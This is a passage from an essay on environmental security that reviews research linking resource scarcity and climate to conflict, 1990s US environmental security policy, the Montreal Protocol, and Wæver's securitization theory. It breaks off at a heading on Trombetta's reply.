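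Elites played a larger part in the conflict in the Senegal River valley. Plans for new dams raised the value of land on the Mauritanian bank, and the ruling Moors rewrote the law to take it from black farmers. After killings there in 1989, ethnic violence left several hundred people dead in Senegal and several hundred in Mauritania, and the two countries nearly went to war. Mauritania declared black citizens living along the river to be Senegalese and forcibly expelled some 70,000 of them. Homer-Dixon calls this "resource capture", in which a powerful group responds to scarcity by taking a larger share for itself.

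This case fits Homer-Dixon's definition of "environmental scarcity", which covers population growth and unequal distribution as well as damage to the resource. The definition reflects how these conflicts develop, but it makes the findings harder to interpret. If a landlord takes a peasant's field, the peasant faces scarcity by this definition even if the soil has not degraded. Evidence that such scarcity leads to violence is therefore partly evidence that injustice leads to violence, which few people doubted.

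Homer-Dixon's account of the Philippines has a similar complication. Like Myers, he linked ruined soil to the communist insurgency, and he added that unequal ownership of the lowlands and population growth had driven farmers onto steep, easily eroded hillsides. But the insurgency weakened after President Marcos fell in 1986, even though Homer-Dixon saw little improvement in the rural economy. He attributed the insurgency's decline partly to the greater legitimacy of an elected government. The hillsides were still eroding, so politics evidently had a strong influence on whether poverty led to rebellion.

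Homer-Dixon's findings on war between states thus mostly supported Deudney, but the two drew different conclusions. Deudney thought environmental decline was unlikely to lead states to attack each other, so he saw little connection with national security. Homer-Dixon expected an upsurge of persistent, scattered violence inside poor countries, violence that Deudney had discussed mainly as a possible step towards war between states.

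### The problem with studying only conflicts

Homer-Dixon acknowledges that he chose cases that seemed at first sight to show a link between environmental change and conflict. In *Armed Conflict and the Environment* (1998), the Norwegian peace researcher Nils Petter Gleditsch lists this way of choosing cases among nine faults of the literature. He also complains that scholars neglected politics and economics, mixed up foreign and domestic conflict, and cited expected future events as evidence.

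To see why the choice of cases matters, suppose that 40 countries have badly eroded soil and 60 don't. Civil war breaks out in 10 of those with eroded soil and 15 of the others.

| | Civil war | No civil war | Share with civil war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eroded soil | 10 | 30 | 25% |
| Healthy soil | 15 | 45 | 25% |

In this example, erosion does not affect the risk of war. But a researcher who visits only the 10 countries with both erosion and war will find ruined farmers in all of them, some of whom have joined the rebels, and can write a convincing account of how erosion led to war. The study leaves out the 30 eroded countries at peace, which would cast doubt on that account.

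Homer-Dixon chose his method to refute the hypothesis that scarcity never causes violent conflict, for which a single sound counterexample would be enough. The method could also show how scarcity operates when it does contribute. Schwartz, Deligiannis and Homer-Dixon (2000), in *The Environment and Violent Conflict*, defended this work against Gleditsch. They called his preferred method a "straightjacket" that would severely constrain research, and argued that case studies complement statistics.

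That is a fair defence of a first round of research, but it doesn't cover the 1994 article's stronger claim that scarcity will bring an upsurge of violence in the coming decades. Making that forecast requires knowing roughly how often scarcity leads to violence. Even the weaker claim requires showing that a particular conflict would not have happened, or would have been milder, without the scarcity. With this many causes at work, a detailed history can make that plausible but can rarely establish it.

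Jon Barnett's *Destabilizing the environment–conflict thesis* (2000) called for research on places where people under similar pressure stayed at peace, which would also teach governments more about prevention. Marc Levy, another critic of the Toronto work, had asked for comparisons between similar places with different levels of violence, but Barnett doubted that anyone could find two places similar enough.

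Barnett also objected that much of the literature was not about the environment. He regards a shortage as mainly an economic problem if the resource has a price and buyers can switch to something else. He would keep the word "environmental" for harms that people can't properly price or replace, such as lost species or a changed climate. By this rule, the fights over oil that writers often cite provide very little evidence about environmental decline.

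Barnett's most serious charge was that the literature was biased, because researchers assumed that people in poor countries would turn to violence when resources ran short but rarely assumed the same of people in rich ones. He thought this served the interests of Western defence establishments, which needed new threats after the Cold War. He may well be right about the motive, but a prediction that serves someone's interests can still be true, and he accepts, based on Homer-Dixon's research, that water is an important factor in violence within states. One of his examples also weakens his case. He argues that if pressure alone explained violence, Nelson Mandela would have turned to militant retribution. But Mandela did help to found the armed wing of the African National Congress in 1961, after years of peaceful protest had failed. His restraint came later, when a political settlement was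 within reach.

In the same year as Gleditsch's critique, Hauge and Ellingsen (1998) published the kind of study he was asking for. *Beyond Environmental Scarcity* compared all countries between 1980 and 1992, including peaceful ones. Deforestation, land degradation and scarce fresh water each raised the risk of armed conflict within a country, especially small-scale conflict, even after they controlled for income and type of government. But economic and political conditions predicted conflict better than scarcity did, and military spending was a better predictor of how severe a conflict became. Homer-Dixon was therefore right that a link exists, but he had no way of knowing its size, as his critics had argued.

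### Rivers and treaties

Researchers have tested the prediction of water wars more thoroughly than the other scenarios and found little support for it. Aaron Wolf, Shira Yoffe and Mark Giordano (2003), in *International Waters: Identifying Basins at Risk*, collected 1,831 dealings between states over shared rivers from 1948 to 1999. They classed 1,228 as cooperative, 507 as conflictive and the rest as neutral. Only 37 involved violence, and 30 of those were between Israel and a neighbour. States signed well over a hundred water treaties in the same period. An essay on the website E-IR, using a different dataset of disputes, also found that governments mostly negotiate. It identified a small group of disputes that nobody seems able to settle, and only one armed clash that caused more than a thousand casualties.

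Counts like these treat a minor protest and a major threat as one event each, and they omit fights between villagers over a well. They also cover decades when most rivers had more spare water than they will have later. Still, they include the peaceful cases that the water-war literature left out. Barnett cites the Okavango, where Angola, Botswana and Namibia set up a joint commission in 1994 in response to growing tension over scarce water.

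Deudney's explanation for the peace is less convincing than his prediction, because neighbours on a river are rarely equally vulnerable to each other. Turkey planned some twenty dams on the upper Euphrates, which according to *On the Threshold* would cut the yearly flow within Syria from 32 billion cubic metres to 20 billion. Syria had no dam to threaten Turkey with in return, but it sheltered Kurdish guerrillas who were fighting the Turkish government. In 1989 the Turkish prime minister suggested holding back the river unless Syria restrained them, a threat he later withdrew. Each government could hurt the other without going to war or attacking a dam.

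The Nile is a harder test, because Egypt fits Homer-Dixon's description of the dangerous case. It is downstream, depends almost wholly on the river and is stronger than its upstream neighbour. President Sadat warned in 1980 that Egypt would use force if Ethiopia blocked its water. Ethiopia built an enormous dam on the Blue Nile, began to fill it in 2020 and inaugurated it in September 2025. Egypt protested repeatedly, but there was no war. Part of Deudney's reasoning applies here, since destroying the dam once its reservoir is full would flood Sudan and then Egypt. Sudan therefore also has a strong interest in peace. The risk of a flood would not have protected the dam while it was empty, so Egypt's restraint must have had other causes, among them distance and the diplomatic damage an attack would do.

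### Temperature and civil war

Most of the statistical work since Hauge and Ellingsen has concerned climate, although Homer-Dixon had expected soil and water to matter much more than climate for decades to come. Weather data make it easier to tell cause from effect. When researchers find war and ruined farmland together, the war may have caused the damage, but war doesn't make a year hotter. Researchers can also compare the same country in hot and cool years, which removes much of the difficulty of finding two similar places.

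Marshall Burke and colleagues (2009), in *Warming Increases the Risk of Civil War in Africa*, linked warmer years to civil war in sub-Saharan countries from 1981 to 2002. They found that a year 1°C warmer raised the share of countries at civil war by 4.5 percentage points, from an average of about 11 per cent, and projected roughly 54 per cent more armed conflict by 2030. Halvard Buhaug (2010), in *Climate Not to Blame for African Civil Wars*, found that the result disappeared under other reasonable choices, such as counting smaller conflicts or only the start of a war. He found that poverty, the end of the Cold War and the exclusion of ethnic groups from power explained the conflicts better. Burke's group defended its finding for the original period but acknowledged that the link weakened considerably when the analysis included later years, in which African economies grew fast. The projection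 to 2030 therefore shouldn't carry much weight.

Burke then joined Solomon Hsiang and Edward Miguel in a much broader survey, *Quantifying the Influence of Climate on Human Conflict* (2013), which combined 60 studies. When a place's weather shifted from normal by one standard deviation (a measure of how much something usually varies) towards heat or extreme rainfall, conflict between groups rose by about 14 per cent. This is a relative increase, so a country with a 5 in 100 chance of conflict in a normal year would have a 5.7 in 100 chance in a year that much hotter.

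Buhaug and 25 other researchers objected in 2014 that many of the 60 studies covered the same African wars and so were not independent evidence, and that averaging riots, land invasions and civil wars into one number hid large differences between them. Another problem that statistical methods cannot easily solve is that these studies measure the effect of a hot year, while climate change is a shift over decades. Farmers and governments may adapt to that shift, or it may wear them down.

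The old criticism of how researchers choose cases also persists. Courtland Adams and colleagues, including Barnett, reviewed the literature in *Sampling Bias in Climate–Conflict Research* (2018). They found that studies examining only a few cases still concentrated on places that had seen conflict, and that researchers favoured countries that were convenient to study over those most exposed to climate change.

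The best guide to specialist opinion is *Climate as a Risk Factor for Armed Conflict*, a 2019 study led by Katharine Mach. Her team put the same questions to eleven experts, including both Burke and Buhaug, in long interviews and then brought them together to discuss their answers. The experts agreed that climate had affected armed conflict within countries. Their best estimates of how much of the past century's conflict risk climate had influenced ranged from 3 to 20 per cent. They ranked poverty, weak government, inequality between groups and a recent history of violence as more important than climate. They put the chance that climate would substantially increase future conflict risk at about 13 per cent with 2°C of warming and 26 per cent with 4°C.

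These are judgements by people who had read the same disputed studies, so they add no new data. The spread from 3 to 20 per cent shows that they still disagreed considerably. But the panel agreed on the direction of the effect and that other causes matter more, which is significant because some of its members had spent years attacking each other's results. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change similarly concluded in 2022 that causes other than climate dominate conflicts within states and that the statistical link with extreme weather is weak.

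### Substitutes and critical minerals

Deudney's claim about substitutable materials has held up less well than his predictions about water. Homer-Dixon criticised this kind of optimism in 1991. He accepted that people had repeatedly found ways round shortages, but argued that several resources were now running short at once and more quickly. He also argued that market prices hardly reflect the scarcity of things nobody owns, such as a mild climate, and that poor countries lack the capital and expertise to develop substitutes. Scarcity can itself reduce the supply of good ideas, he added, because it leads interest groups to fight to protect what they have and makes it harder for governments to carry out reforms.

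This is persuasive for soil and water in poor countries. But Deudney's claim was about industrial materials, and China's export restrictions have recently tested it. China refines about nine tenths of the world's rare earths, a group of metals used in strong magnets. It held back exports to Japan during a territorial quarrel in 2010. In February 2025 it put export controls on several metals, including indium, which CNAS had used as its example in 2009. Controls on rare earths and magnets followed in April, and within weeks Ford had to stop work at a plant in Chicago. China announced much wider controls in October and suspended them the next month, after Presidents Trump and Xi met.

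Deudney's claim that dependence on foreign resources was no longer a major threat to a country's military security and political autonomy now looks wrong. Manufacturers can find substitutes, but this takes years, and a car plant that runs out of magnets can't wait for engineers to design a motor without them. After 2010, manufacturers learned to use less of the scarcest rare earths, new mines opened outside China, and prices fell back sharply. Yet China still had enough control of the market in 2025 to halt production at factories abroad.

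His prediction about war has fared better. Governments answered the Chinese controls with tariffs, subsidies for mines, stockpiles and negotiation. Invading China would have made little sense, given the burdens of conquest that Deudney described. Greenland fits his prediction less well, because it has large deposits of rare earths and very few inhabitants to resist an invader. In January 2025 Trump, then president-elect, refused to rule out using force to acquire it, although he spoke mainly of its military importance.

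These disputes arose because China deliberately restricted supply to gain an advantage over particular countries, not because minerals were running out. Mineral dependence is therefore a much better candidate for national security policy than soil erosion, because it involves a rival that intends to harm another state. By Barnett's rule, it is hardly an environmental problem.

### If climate causes civil wars but not wars between states

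The evidence as a whole suggests that a worse climate somewhat raises the risk of civil conflict and has little visible effect on war between states. Deudney's scenarios don't settle what this means for national security. Civil war is organised violence, and rebels may threaten a state's survival more directly than any neighbour does. A drought that brings recruits to an insurgency in the Philippines or Mali affects that country's national security even in the narrow sense that Deudney preferred. The same drought affects the United States less directly, through refugees, threatened allies or pressure to intervene.

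Homer-Dixon thought that such civil conflicts could spread to other countries. Revolutionary governments are good at mobilising for war, and some kinds of dictatorship become more aggressive abroad when they face revolt at home. In 1978, the brutal governments of Uganda and Cambodia attacked their neighbours even while ruining their own countries. These paths to war are long and uncertain, though, and the civil conflict that comes first will give a government that plans for them plenty of warning.

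Even if climate contributes to civil war, it doesn't follow that the armed forces should deal with it. Mach's experts gave more weight to poverty, weak government and inequality than to climate, which suggests that schools, honest courts and a share of power for excluded groups would prevent more violence than soldiers could. Arming the threatened government might even make things worse. *On the Threshold* cites research suggesting that insurgency is most likely under "semi-repressive" regimes, where opponents have enough freedom to organise but no peaceful way to get what they want.

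Defence ministries still have some role in conflicts linked to environmental decline, because soldiers can protect villages and keep rival groups apart while slower remedies take effect. The danger is letting those ministries define the problem. In the Senegal River valley, black farmers needed secure rights to their land, but the Mauritanian government treated them as foreigners and drove them across the river. Some of them then came back to raid for the cattle they had lost.

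## Environmental security policy in Washington in the 1990s

George H. W. Bush linked environmental stress to political conflict in his National Security Strategy of 1991, the public document in which a president sets out his security aims. Bill Clinton became president in January 1993, with Al Gore as his vice president, and within two years his administration had made the environment part of the main security departments' work. It added offices, staff and some money, in the first large attempt to put into practice the link that Deudney opposed.

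### Three offices and their work

The Wilson Center, which launched a regular report on environmental security in 1995, highlighted three new offices: a Global Environmental Affairs directorate at the National Security Council, an Under Secretary of State for Global Affairs, and an office for environmental security at the Defense Department.

Eileen Claussen, who ran the directorate on the president's security staff, argued in a 1994 speech that shortages of cropland, water, fish and forests were already contributing to conflicts abroad. She also warned of direct harm to the United States, citing an insurance company's estimate that warming of 0.9 degrees could bring a third more hurricanes ashore. She remarked that no foreign army had done that much damage since the War of 1812. She proposed family planning, secure land titles for farmers, greener lending by development banks and trade in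 clean technology. She admitted that the job of redirecting foreign aid was "almost insurmountable" because total aid was shrinking.

Timothy Wirth, a former senator from Colorado, took the State Department post. The administration was proudest of its part in the 1994 population conference in Cairo, where governments agreed on a programme of family planning, health care and education for women. In April 1997 the State Department published its first annual report on the environment and foreign policy. According to a later Wilson Center collection of official statements, Gore wrote in the report that the United States had moved beyond Cold War definitions of its strategic interests. These efforts were ordinary diplomacy, much as Jessica Tuchman Mathews had wanted.

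Sherri Wasserman Goodman headed the Pentagon's environmental security office, which opened in 1993. In a speech the next year, she described a broad mission, from responsible conduct on American bases to deterring regional conflicts over scarce resources. Geoffrey and David Dabelko found that in practice the office concentrated on "compliance, conservation, cleanup and pollution prevention plus technology". That meant making the armed forces obey environmental law, removing toxic waste and looking after the Pentagon's land. William Perry, the secretary of defense, said this work protected the health of soldiers and their families, kept training grounds usable and avoided larger bills later. Beginning in 1992, Congress also provided more than $420 million for the Strategic Environmental Research and Development Program, which grew out of Sam Nunn's proposal.

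The Pentagon would have had to do much of the cleanup anyway. In 1992 Congress had allowed states to fine federal facilities, including military bases, for breaking hazardous waste rules, and bases that closed after the Cold War needed cleaning before anyone else could use them. The cleanup helped people who lived nearby. But Deudney had never denied that armies pollute, and cleaning up its own solvents and fuel doesn't show that an army can stop other people from clearing forests.

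Officials had similar doubts. In March 1995 an adviser to the secretary of defense chaired a discussion group at the Wilson Center on which institutions should handle environmental threats. One participant said the Defense Department had the wrong instruments because force could not solve any of the problems on the list. Another thought the government already had the right instruments, since thousands of civil servants worked on such problems, but coordinated them badly. A third observed that many of those at the table had come on their own initiative, not because their agencies' leaders had asked them to.

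### Spy satellites

The intelligence agencies had decades of sharp photographs of places that few people had measured, which environmental scientists wanted and could not get elsewhere. At Gore's urging, the CIA set up an Environmental Task Force, which gave selected scientists access to secret images and data. The task force also looked for ways to remove sensitive details so that the agencies could release the data. The work continued as Medea, a project in which civilian scientists and CIA analysts assessed how useful the archive was for studying deforestation and climate change.

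James Woolsey, the director of the CIA, compared this with disaster relief. Armies are designed for war, he said, but are often the best equipped to deal with floods and earthquakes. The CIA had recently used satellite images to draw detailed maps of flooded areas in the Midwest. He had also suggested to the head of Russian intelligence that they swap photographs, since the CIA had the best pictures of Lake Baikal and the Russians had the best ones of the Great Lakes.

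The project is a better argument for involving security agencies than anything in Goodman's mission statement. The satellites were already in orbit, so the extra cost was low, and the scientists used the images without giving the CIA control of environmental policy. The project also reduced secrecy, whereas Deudney had expected security institutions to bring secrecy with them. In February 1995 Clinton ordered the release of more than 860,000 satellite photographs from the 1960s and early 1970s, which researchers still use to measure changes in land and ice. The images could show that a forest was shrinking, but the officials who could protect it worked outside the security agencies.

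### "The Coming Anarchy"

The American journalist Robert Kaplan gave the policy its most vivid justification in "The Coming Anarchy", an article published in the *Atlantic Monthly* in February 1994. He described West African countries where fast-growing populations, crowded cities, ruined land and cheap weapons were producing constant violence and a stream of refugees. He expected the same conditions to bring down governments elsewhere, and rich countries to suffer the consequences too. He called the environment the national security issue of the early twenty-first century.

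Wirth had a copy of the article sent to every American embassy. According to Matthew's *In Defense of Environment and Security Research* (2002), Clinton and Gore saw it as a concise account of the crisis they had met in Somalia and were then facing in Haiti. Clinton told the National Academy of Sciences in June 1994 that the article and Thomas Homer-Dixon's "more academic treatment" had gripped him. He imagined a world in which a few million people lived like characters in a television soap opera and everyone else lived in a *Road Warrior* film.

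Kaplan had drawn heavily on Homer-Dixon's research but kept few of its qualifications. Critics called Kaplan's essay alarmist, one-dimensional and culturally insensitive. Later research also cast doubt on his account of West Africa. Matthew cites the economist Paul Collier's study of 47 civil wars between 1965 and 1999, which found that war was more likely in countries that depended on raw material exports, had low incomes and were growing slowly. Collier argued that the fighters either wanted to plunder natural resources or needed to do so to pay for the war. In Sierra Leone the rebels sold diamonds, which were valuable and easy to carry. Resources that can be plundered explain much more about such a war than a shortage of farmland does.

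Officials soon used the scarcity argument to explain the worst violence of the decade. In a speech on 12 July 1994, as the genocide in Rwanda was ending, Wirth said resource scarcity was a root cause of the conflicts in Rwanda, Haiti and the Mexican state of Chiapas. He said that Rwandan women had on average more than eight children and that food production had fallen by 20 per cent during the 1980s. Extremists in the government and the army planned the genocide, though pressure on land probably made it easier to recruit killers. In January the commander of the United Nations force had warned New York that the extremists were preparing it. Someone who attributes the killing mainly to overcrowding will recommend family planning, which takes a generation, whereas acting on the UN commander's warning required soldiers within weeks.

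Deudney had predicted that a security framing would direct attention to foreigners' behaviour, and some evidence supports this. In its 1994 security strategy, the administration named wasteful consumption in rich countries as a root of environmental decline. But Wirth's and Claussen's examples of conflict came almost entirely from poor countries, and Wirth's account of Rwanda began with its birth rate. A participant in one of the Wilson Center's discussions complained that people were stressing population growth and violence, and neglecting consumption and energy, because this won support for the link to security. Americans could do more about their own energy use than about the Rwandan birth rate, but energy use was a much less dramatic explanation for war.

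### For and against the Pentagon's role

Kent Hughes Butts, of the US Army War College, wrote the case for Pentagon involvement that Deudney and Matthew included in *Contested Grounds*. According to Matthew's summary, Butts argued that the effort to integrate environmental security into the Defense Department's programmes had improved compliance with environmental law and increased base cleanup and research on green technology. The Dabelkos list Butts among the military writers who wanted the armed forces to plan for environmental stress as a threat to the stability of foreign states.

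Butts is convincing about the armed forces' own conduct. They can change their habits quickly once their leaders give the order, and few civilian polluters are so easy to command. Military involvement can also help when the polluter is another country's navy. In 1996 the United States, Norway and Russia agreed to work together on the radioactive waste of Russia's northern fleet. The waste lay on closed military sites, and officers could speak directly to other officers about it. Butts's argument is weaker on planning for unstable states, because by the time an army has something to do there, the easier chances to prevent violence have usually passed.

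The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, attacked the whole policy in its paper *Green Wars*. The paper accused the Defense Department, the CIA and the State Department of taking up environmental threats to justify their budgets in a more peaceful world. Cato feared that the policy would militarise environmental issues, infringe civil liberties and draw the United States into other countries' affairs. The charge about budgets is plausible, and some left-wing critics of the military made it too. But Cato conceded that the practical activities were "still fairly limited", which is hard to reconcile with its more alarming predictions. The American intervention in Haiti in September 1994 came closest to being an environmental war in these years. Deforestation did help to drive Haitian refugees towards Florida, but the troops went to Haiti to restore an elected president.

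Richard Matthew defended the decade's environmental security policy in 2002, when Washington's attention had moved to terrorism. He listed practical as well as intellectual gains. The armed forces had become greener, scientists had seen the satellite archive, and the Defense Department, the Energy Department and the Environmental Protection Agency had signed an agreement to cooperate in 1996. NATO and several national militaries had held conferences on the environment, a fairly uncontroversial subject that gave officers from different countries a chance to build trust. Matthew also thought that treating the environment as a security issue helped conservation, because much of the research recommended development aid and fair access to land as ways to prevent violence.

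Matthew admitted that neither Medea nor the CIA's environmental centre was entirely successful, and that nobody could yet estimate what the military conferences had done for peace. He hoped that the experience of sharing information between agencies would help in the fight against terrorism. That would be a real benefit to security, but it would do nothing for the environment. This sharing also seems not to have spread far, since Matthew himself blamed poor communication between agencies for making the attacks of September 2001 easier.

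Floyd (2010) interviewed former officials for *Security and the Environment* and used a revised form of securitization theory both to explain the policy and to judge it morally. That moral judgement depends heavily on who gained from the policy. Judging by what the offices did, the armed forces gained most. They met their legal duties, protected their own people and training land, and acquired a popular new purpose just after losing their main enemy. Scientists gained data, and neighbours of polluted bases gained cleaner water. Hill farmers in the Philippines, whose eroded fields had been used as evidence for linking environmental degradation to security, gained very little.

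Floyd dates the policy from 1993 and finds that it had vanished from the government's agenda by the end of George W. Bush's presidency. The Pentagon merged Goodman's former office into one that also managed buildings and land. The armed forces then argued that environmental rules were hindering training for war. In 2002 Congress exempted military training from the law that protects migratory birds, and in 2003 it loosened the rules on endangered species and marine mammals. As it prepared for war, the Pentagon used the authority of national security against environmental law, although advocates had hoped that authority would help the environment.

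### Levy's objection

Marc Levy's article "Is the Environment a National Security Issue?" appeared in *International Security* in 1995, when the Clinton programme was at its height. Levy asked which environmental problems could directly threaten vital US interests. He excluded acid rain because trees and sport fishing are not vital national interests. Ozone depletion and catastrophic warming came closest to qualifying. According to *The Wilson Quarterly*, he doubted that calling even these two problems security issues would help, and thought it might hinder action.

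Levy also doubted the public's ability to judge environmental risks. He cited a 1987 Environmental Protection Agency study, which found that people's fears bore little relation to the size of the dangers. If voters came to believe that every international environmental problem threatened the nation, they might press the government to spend money on the wrong ones.

Homer-Dixon replied to Levy in their exchange *Environment and Security*, which the journal printed in the winter of 1995–96. He agreed that ozone loss and climate change were direct threats to American security, and that many people used the word "security" to make environmental problems look bigger and win attention for them. But he called Levy's focus on American interests parochial. He argued that shortages of land, firewood and water were already hurting hundreds of millions of people in poor countries, while ozone loss and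 warming were unlikely to threaten Americans soon.

Levy replied that nearly everyone who wrote about environment and security ended by asking the United States to change its policies, often at considerable expense. Congress would want to know what Americans would get for the money. He did not expect Congress to accept that violence in poor countries endangered the United States, and thought other appeals might work better. Claussen's shrinking aid budget suggests that Levy understood Congress well. His argument does not concern how much the poor deserve help, and Homer-Dixon was right to insist that their problems were more pressing.

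Levy also proposed starting with violence itself. If the aim is to save people from war, it hardly matters whether soil erosion or a corrupt army caused it, and the best way to prevent it may have nothing to do with the environment. He pointed to the political scientist Ted Gurr, who studied ethnic conflicts from mild to extreme and recommended clearer rights for minorities, mediation, and early warning followed by international action. Rwanda is a strong case for this approach.

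### The Montreal Protocol as a comparison

Chemists proposed in 1974 that chlorofluorocarbons, gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, would rise into the upper atmosphere and destroy ozone, which blocks ultraviolet light. The United States banned most spray cans that used them in 1978. In 1985 governments signed the Vienna Convention, which committed them to little beyond research and further talks. British scientists reported a large seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica the same year. In the 1987 Montreal Protocol, governments agreed to freeze their use of the main chlorofluorocarbons and then halve it by the end of the century. The Senate approved the treaty by 83 votes to 0.

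The government had a good reason to move quickly. The Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the controls would cost the United States about $21 billion. If the country acted alone, the benefits would be about $1.4 trillion, mostly from fewer skin cancer deaths over many decades. With the treaty in force, they would be about $3.6 trillion. These figures depend heavily on how economists value a life saved far in the future. But the benefit of acting alone was about 65 times the cost, so the estimate could be badly wrong without changing the decision.

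The United States' position on ozone differed from the collective-action problem in the polluted Mediterranean, where no country would treat its sewage without a treaty. Each Mediterranean country would pay more to stop polluting than it would gain from its own restraint, but less than it would gain if every country stopped. The United States would have gained much more from banning ozone-depleting chemicals than the ban cost, even if every other country had refused, and the treaty more than doubled its benefit.

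China and India had released very little of the ozone-depleting chemicals and wanted cheap refrigerators, so at first they stayed out of the ozone treaty. The treaty gave poor countries ten extra years to comply and restricted trade in the chemicals with countries that did not join. In 1990 its members set up a fund to help pay for new equipment. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Mathews had asked for monitoring, enforcement and compensation in environmental treaties, and the ozone agreements came to include all three.

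Even the Cold War did not prevent agreement on the Montreal Protocol. Soviet negotiators obtained a clause that let their country count factories already under construction towards its permitted production. The concession allowed slightly more damage to the ozone layer but kept a military rival of the United States in the agreement. The negotiators were evidently not judging each clause by whether it gave one superpower an advantage over the other.

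Hough counts ozone as another kind of security success. He argues that fear of cataracts and skin cancer pushed the problem up the international agenda, and that this was a human security issue because people, not states, were in danger. That is a reasonable use of the term, but it doesn't justify the national security label. People were afraid of cancer, and health agencies and chemists knew what to do about it. Governments also tightened the treaty in 1990 and 1992, before Clinton's new offices existed.

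Action on ozone sometimes followed alarm, too. Reason's *The Hole Story* (1992) complained that NASA had frightened Americans early that year with talk of an ozone hole over the Northern Hemisphere. After a Senate vote, Bush moved the American deadline for ending the use of chlorofluorocarbons from 2000 to the end of 1995. The northern hole didn't appear, and a NASA scientist told the magazine that the agency had "really jumped the gun". A health scare can evidently produce the same haste that Deudney feared from a security scare. Here the haste did little harm, because the chemicals had to be phased out anyway and industry was able to meet the earlier date.

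The ozone case proves that governments can act quickly on an environmental problem without labelling it a security threat. It doesn't establish that the label would have slowed the response, as Levy suspected, because a single case without the label offers no comparison. Levy had criticised Homer-Dixon for studying only places where scarcity and violence occurred together, and his own argument from ozone has the same weakness. He would have needed to compare problems of similar cost and difficulty, only some of which were labelled security threats.

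The policy on acid rain was a second success. In 1990 Congress capped the sulphur dioxide that American power stations could emit at roughly half its earlier level and let companies trade permits. It did not need to believe that damage to lakes threatened national security to do so. Climate change is the obvious contrasting case. The administration listed it among the security risks in its 1994 strategy and promised to bring greenhouse gas emissions back to their 1990 level by 2000, but emissions in 2000 were roughly 15 per cent above that level. In July 1997 the Senate voted 95 to 0 against joining any climate treaty that exempted developing countries or would seriously harm the American economy.

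The security label probably didn't cause that failure. Fossil fuels supplied more than four fifths of the country's energy and were harder to replace than chlorofluorocarbons, which were a small business with substitutes on the way. Senators also worried about losing factories to China and Mexico. But these votes are evidence against the hope that security language would win priority and money. The label had worked in the 1950s, when Eisenhower justified the interstate highways as a defence measure and Congress paid for science teaching through the National Defense Education Act. Congress feared the Soviet Union then, and voters got roads and schools from the spending, whereas by 1997 the Soviet Union was gone and voters would have faced higher petrol prices.

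## Securitization theory and the reply that security can change, 1995–2021

Mathews, Deudney and Levy disagreed about whether environmental harm belongs under national security, but they all treated a security problem as something that exists before anyone names it. The Danish political scientist Ole Wæver, in *Securitization and Desecuritization* (1995), asked instead what state representatives do when they call something a security problem. He argued that they claim "a special right to use whatever means are necessary" to stop it.

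Wæver argues that an issue becomes a security issue when people in authority declare it to be one, a process he calls securitization. Philosophers of language call such a declaration a speech act, meaning an utterance that does something instead of describing something. Wæver compares it to making a promise or naming a ship. Asking whether "I promise" is true makes no sense, because saying the words creates the promise.

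### How an issue becomes a security issue

In 1998 Wæver, Barry Buzan and Jaap de Wilde turned the idea into a method in their book *Security: A New Framework for Analysis*. Their approach became known as the Copenhagen School. In their account, a speaker with some authority says that something threatens the survival of a referent object, the thing in need of protection. The speaker uses this to justify exceptional measures, and an audience accepts the claim or doesn't.

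The measures need not be military. Angela Oels, in *From 'Securitization' of Climate Change to 'Climatization' of the Security Field* (2012), gives the bank rescues of the financial crisis as a prime example. In September 2008 Henry Paulson, the US treasury secretary, warned Congress that the financial system might collapse. He was the speaker, the financial system was the referent object, and Congress was the audience. His first draft of a rescue plan would have let the Treasury spend $700 billion on bad assets and barred courts from reviewing its decisions.

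The House of Representatives voted down a revised plan on 29 September, share prices plunged, and the House passed another version four days later. By then Congress had restored some court review. Buzan and his colleagues would say that the speaker has made only a "securitizing move" until the audience agrees. The issue then counts as securitized, even if the government never uses its new powers.

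Wæver thinks it is a coincidence that states have usually relied on armies as their last resort. In his view, other security issues share with war a contest whose outcome decides everything else. A state that loses its sovereignty can no longer settle other questions for itself, so it must deal with threats to its sovereignty first. A polluted river can kill a great many people and still fail this demanding test, because it need not threaten the state's existence.

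### Why Wæver preferred desecuritization

Wæver disagrees that more security is better, as people who want a wider definition of security usually assume. He objects that the people who hold the special right that comes with invoking security also decide when to claim it. Opposing a ruling elite, he writes, is like playing against someone who can change the rules at any time. He quotes Thomas Hobbes, who gave the sovereign the right to judge both what peace requires and what endangers it. Officials can easily use that right to serve themselves, and Wæver sees no simple way to stop them.

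Wæver's clearest example was communist Eastern Europe, where governments could treat almost any demand for change as a threat to the survival of the system, so reformers had to avoid giving them a pretext for a crackdown. From 1969 West Germany tried to help through its *Ostpolitik*, a policy of accepting the post-war borders and trading with the East, which made it harder for communist rulers to present every contact with the West as a danger. Wæver calls this kind of change desecuritization, the return of an issue from emergency treatment to ordinary politics. The example favours his argument, though historians still argue about whether West German loans also helped to keep those governments in power.

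Wæver was sceptical about treating the environment as a security issue. He wrote that the word "security" still brings to mind a threat and a state defending against it, which "is not always an improvement". Like Deudney, he noted that environmental harm is mostly unintended, whereas security politics developed around contests between opposing wills.

Wæver thought many of the reformers had never asked what makes something a security issue. Ullman and Mathews keep writing "not only", "also" and "more than", which suggested to him that they had adopted the military concept and merely added to the list of threats. The peace researchers Johan Galtung and Jan Øberg went further and based security on four human needs: survival, development, freedom and identity. Wæver thought their concept had lost its content, because nearly anything can threaten one of these needs. He also thought they were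 unintentionally helping securitization to spread, while the strategists they hoped to influence ignored them.

Wæver reaches a conclusion close to Deudney's for different reasons. Deudney's case rests on the four differences between violence and environmental harm, so it does not apply to an armed attack, which he is content to leave to national security institutions. Wæver's warning applies to any threat, because a government that claims special powers against a real invader also escapes ordinary scrutiny. He would like to return even military rivalry to ordinary politics where possible.

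Deudney feared that security thinking would serve the environment badly, while Wæver was more concerned about democracy. An emergency decree that closed every coal-fired power station within a year might greatly help the climate, but it would be the kind of rule by exception that Wæver warned against.

The record up to 2012 was reassuring on democracy. Oels compared climate change with the terrorist attacks of 2001 and the financial crisis. In both those cases, heads of government held repeated crisis talks and rushed laws through with little consultation, and she argues that some of the laws violated fundamental rights. Governments dealt with climate change in existing forums and ordinary treaty negotiations. She concludes that its securitization had failed by the Copenhagen School's own standard and was no cause for worry.

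Wæver's preference for ordinary politics assumes that it will deal with the problem. Sometimes it does, as when Congress capped sulphur dioxide emissions in 1990. But an issue that loses its security label may also disappear from the agenda, as Rita Floyd has pointed out and as the fate of Clinton's environmental security offices illustrates. Desecuritization is therefore much less attractive when it leads to neglect than when it leads to open debate.

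### Trombetta's reply

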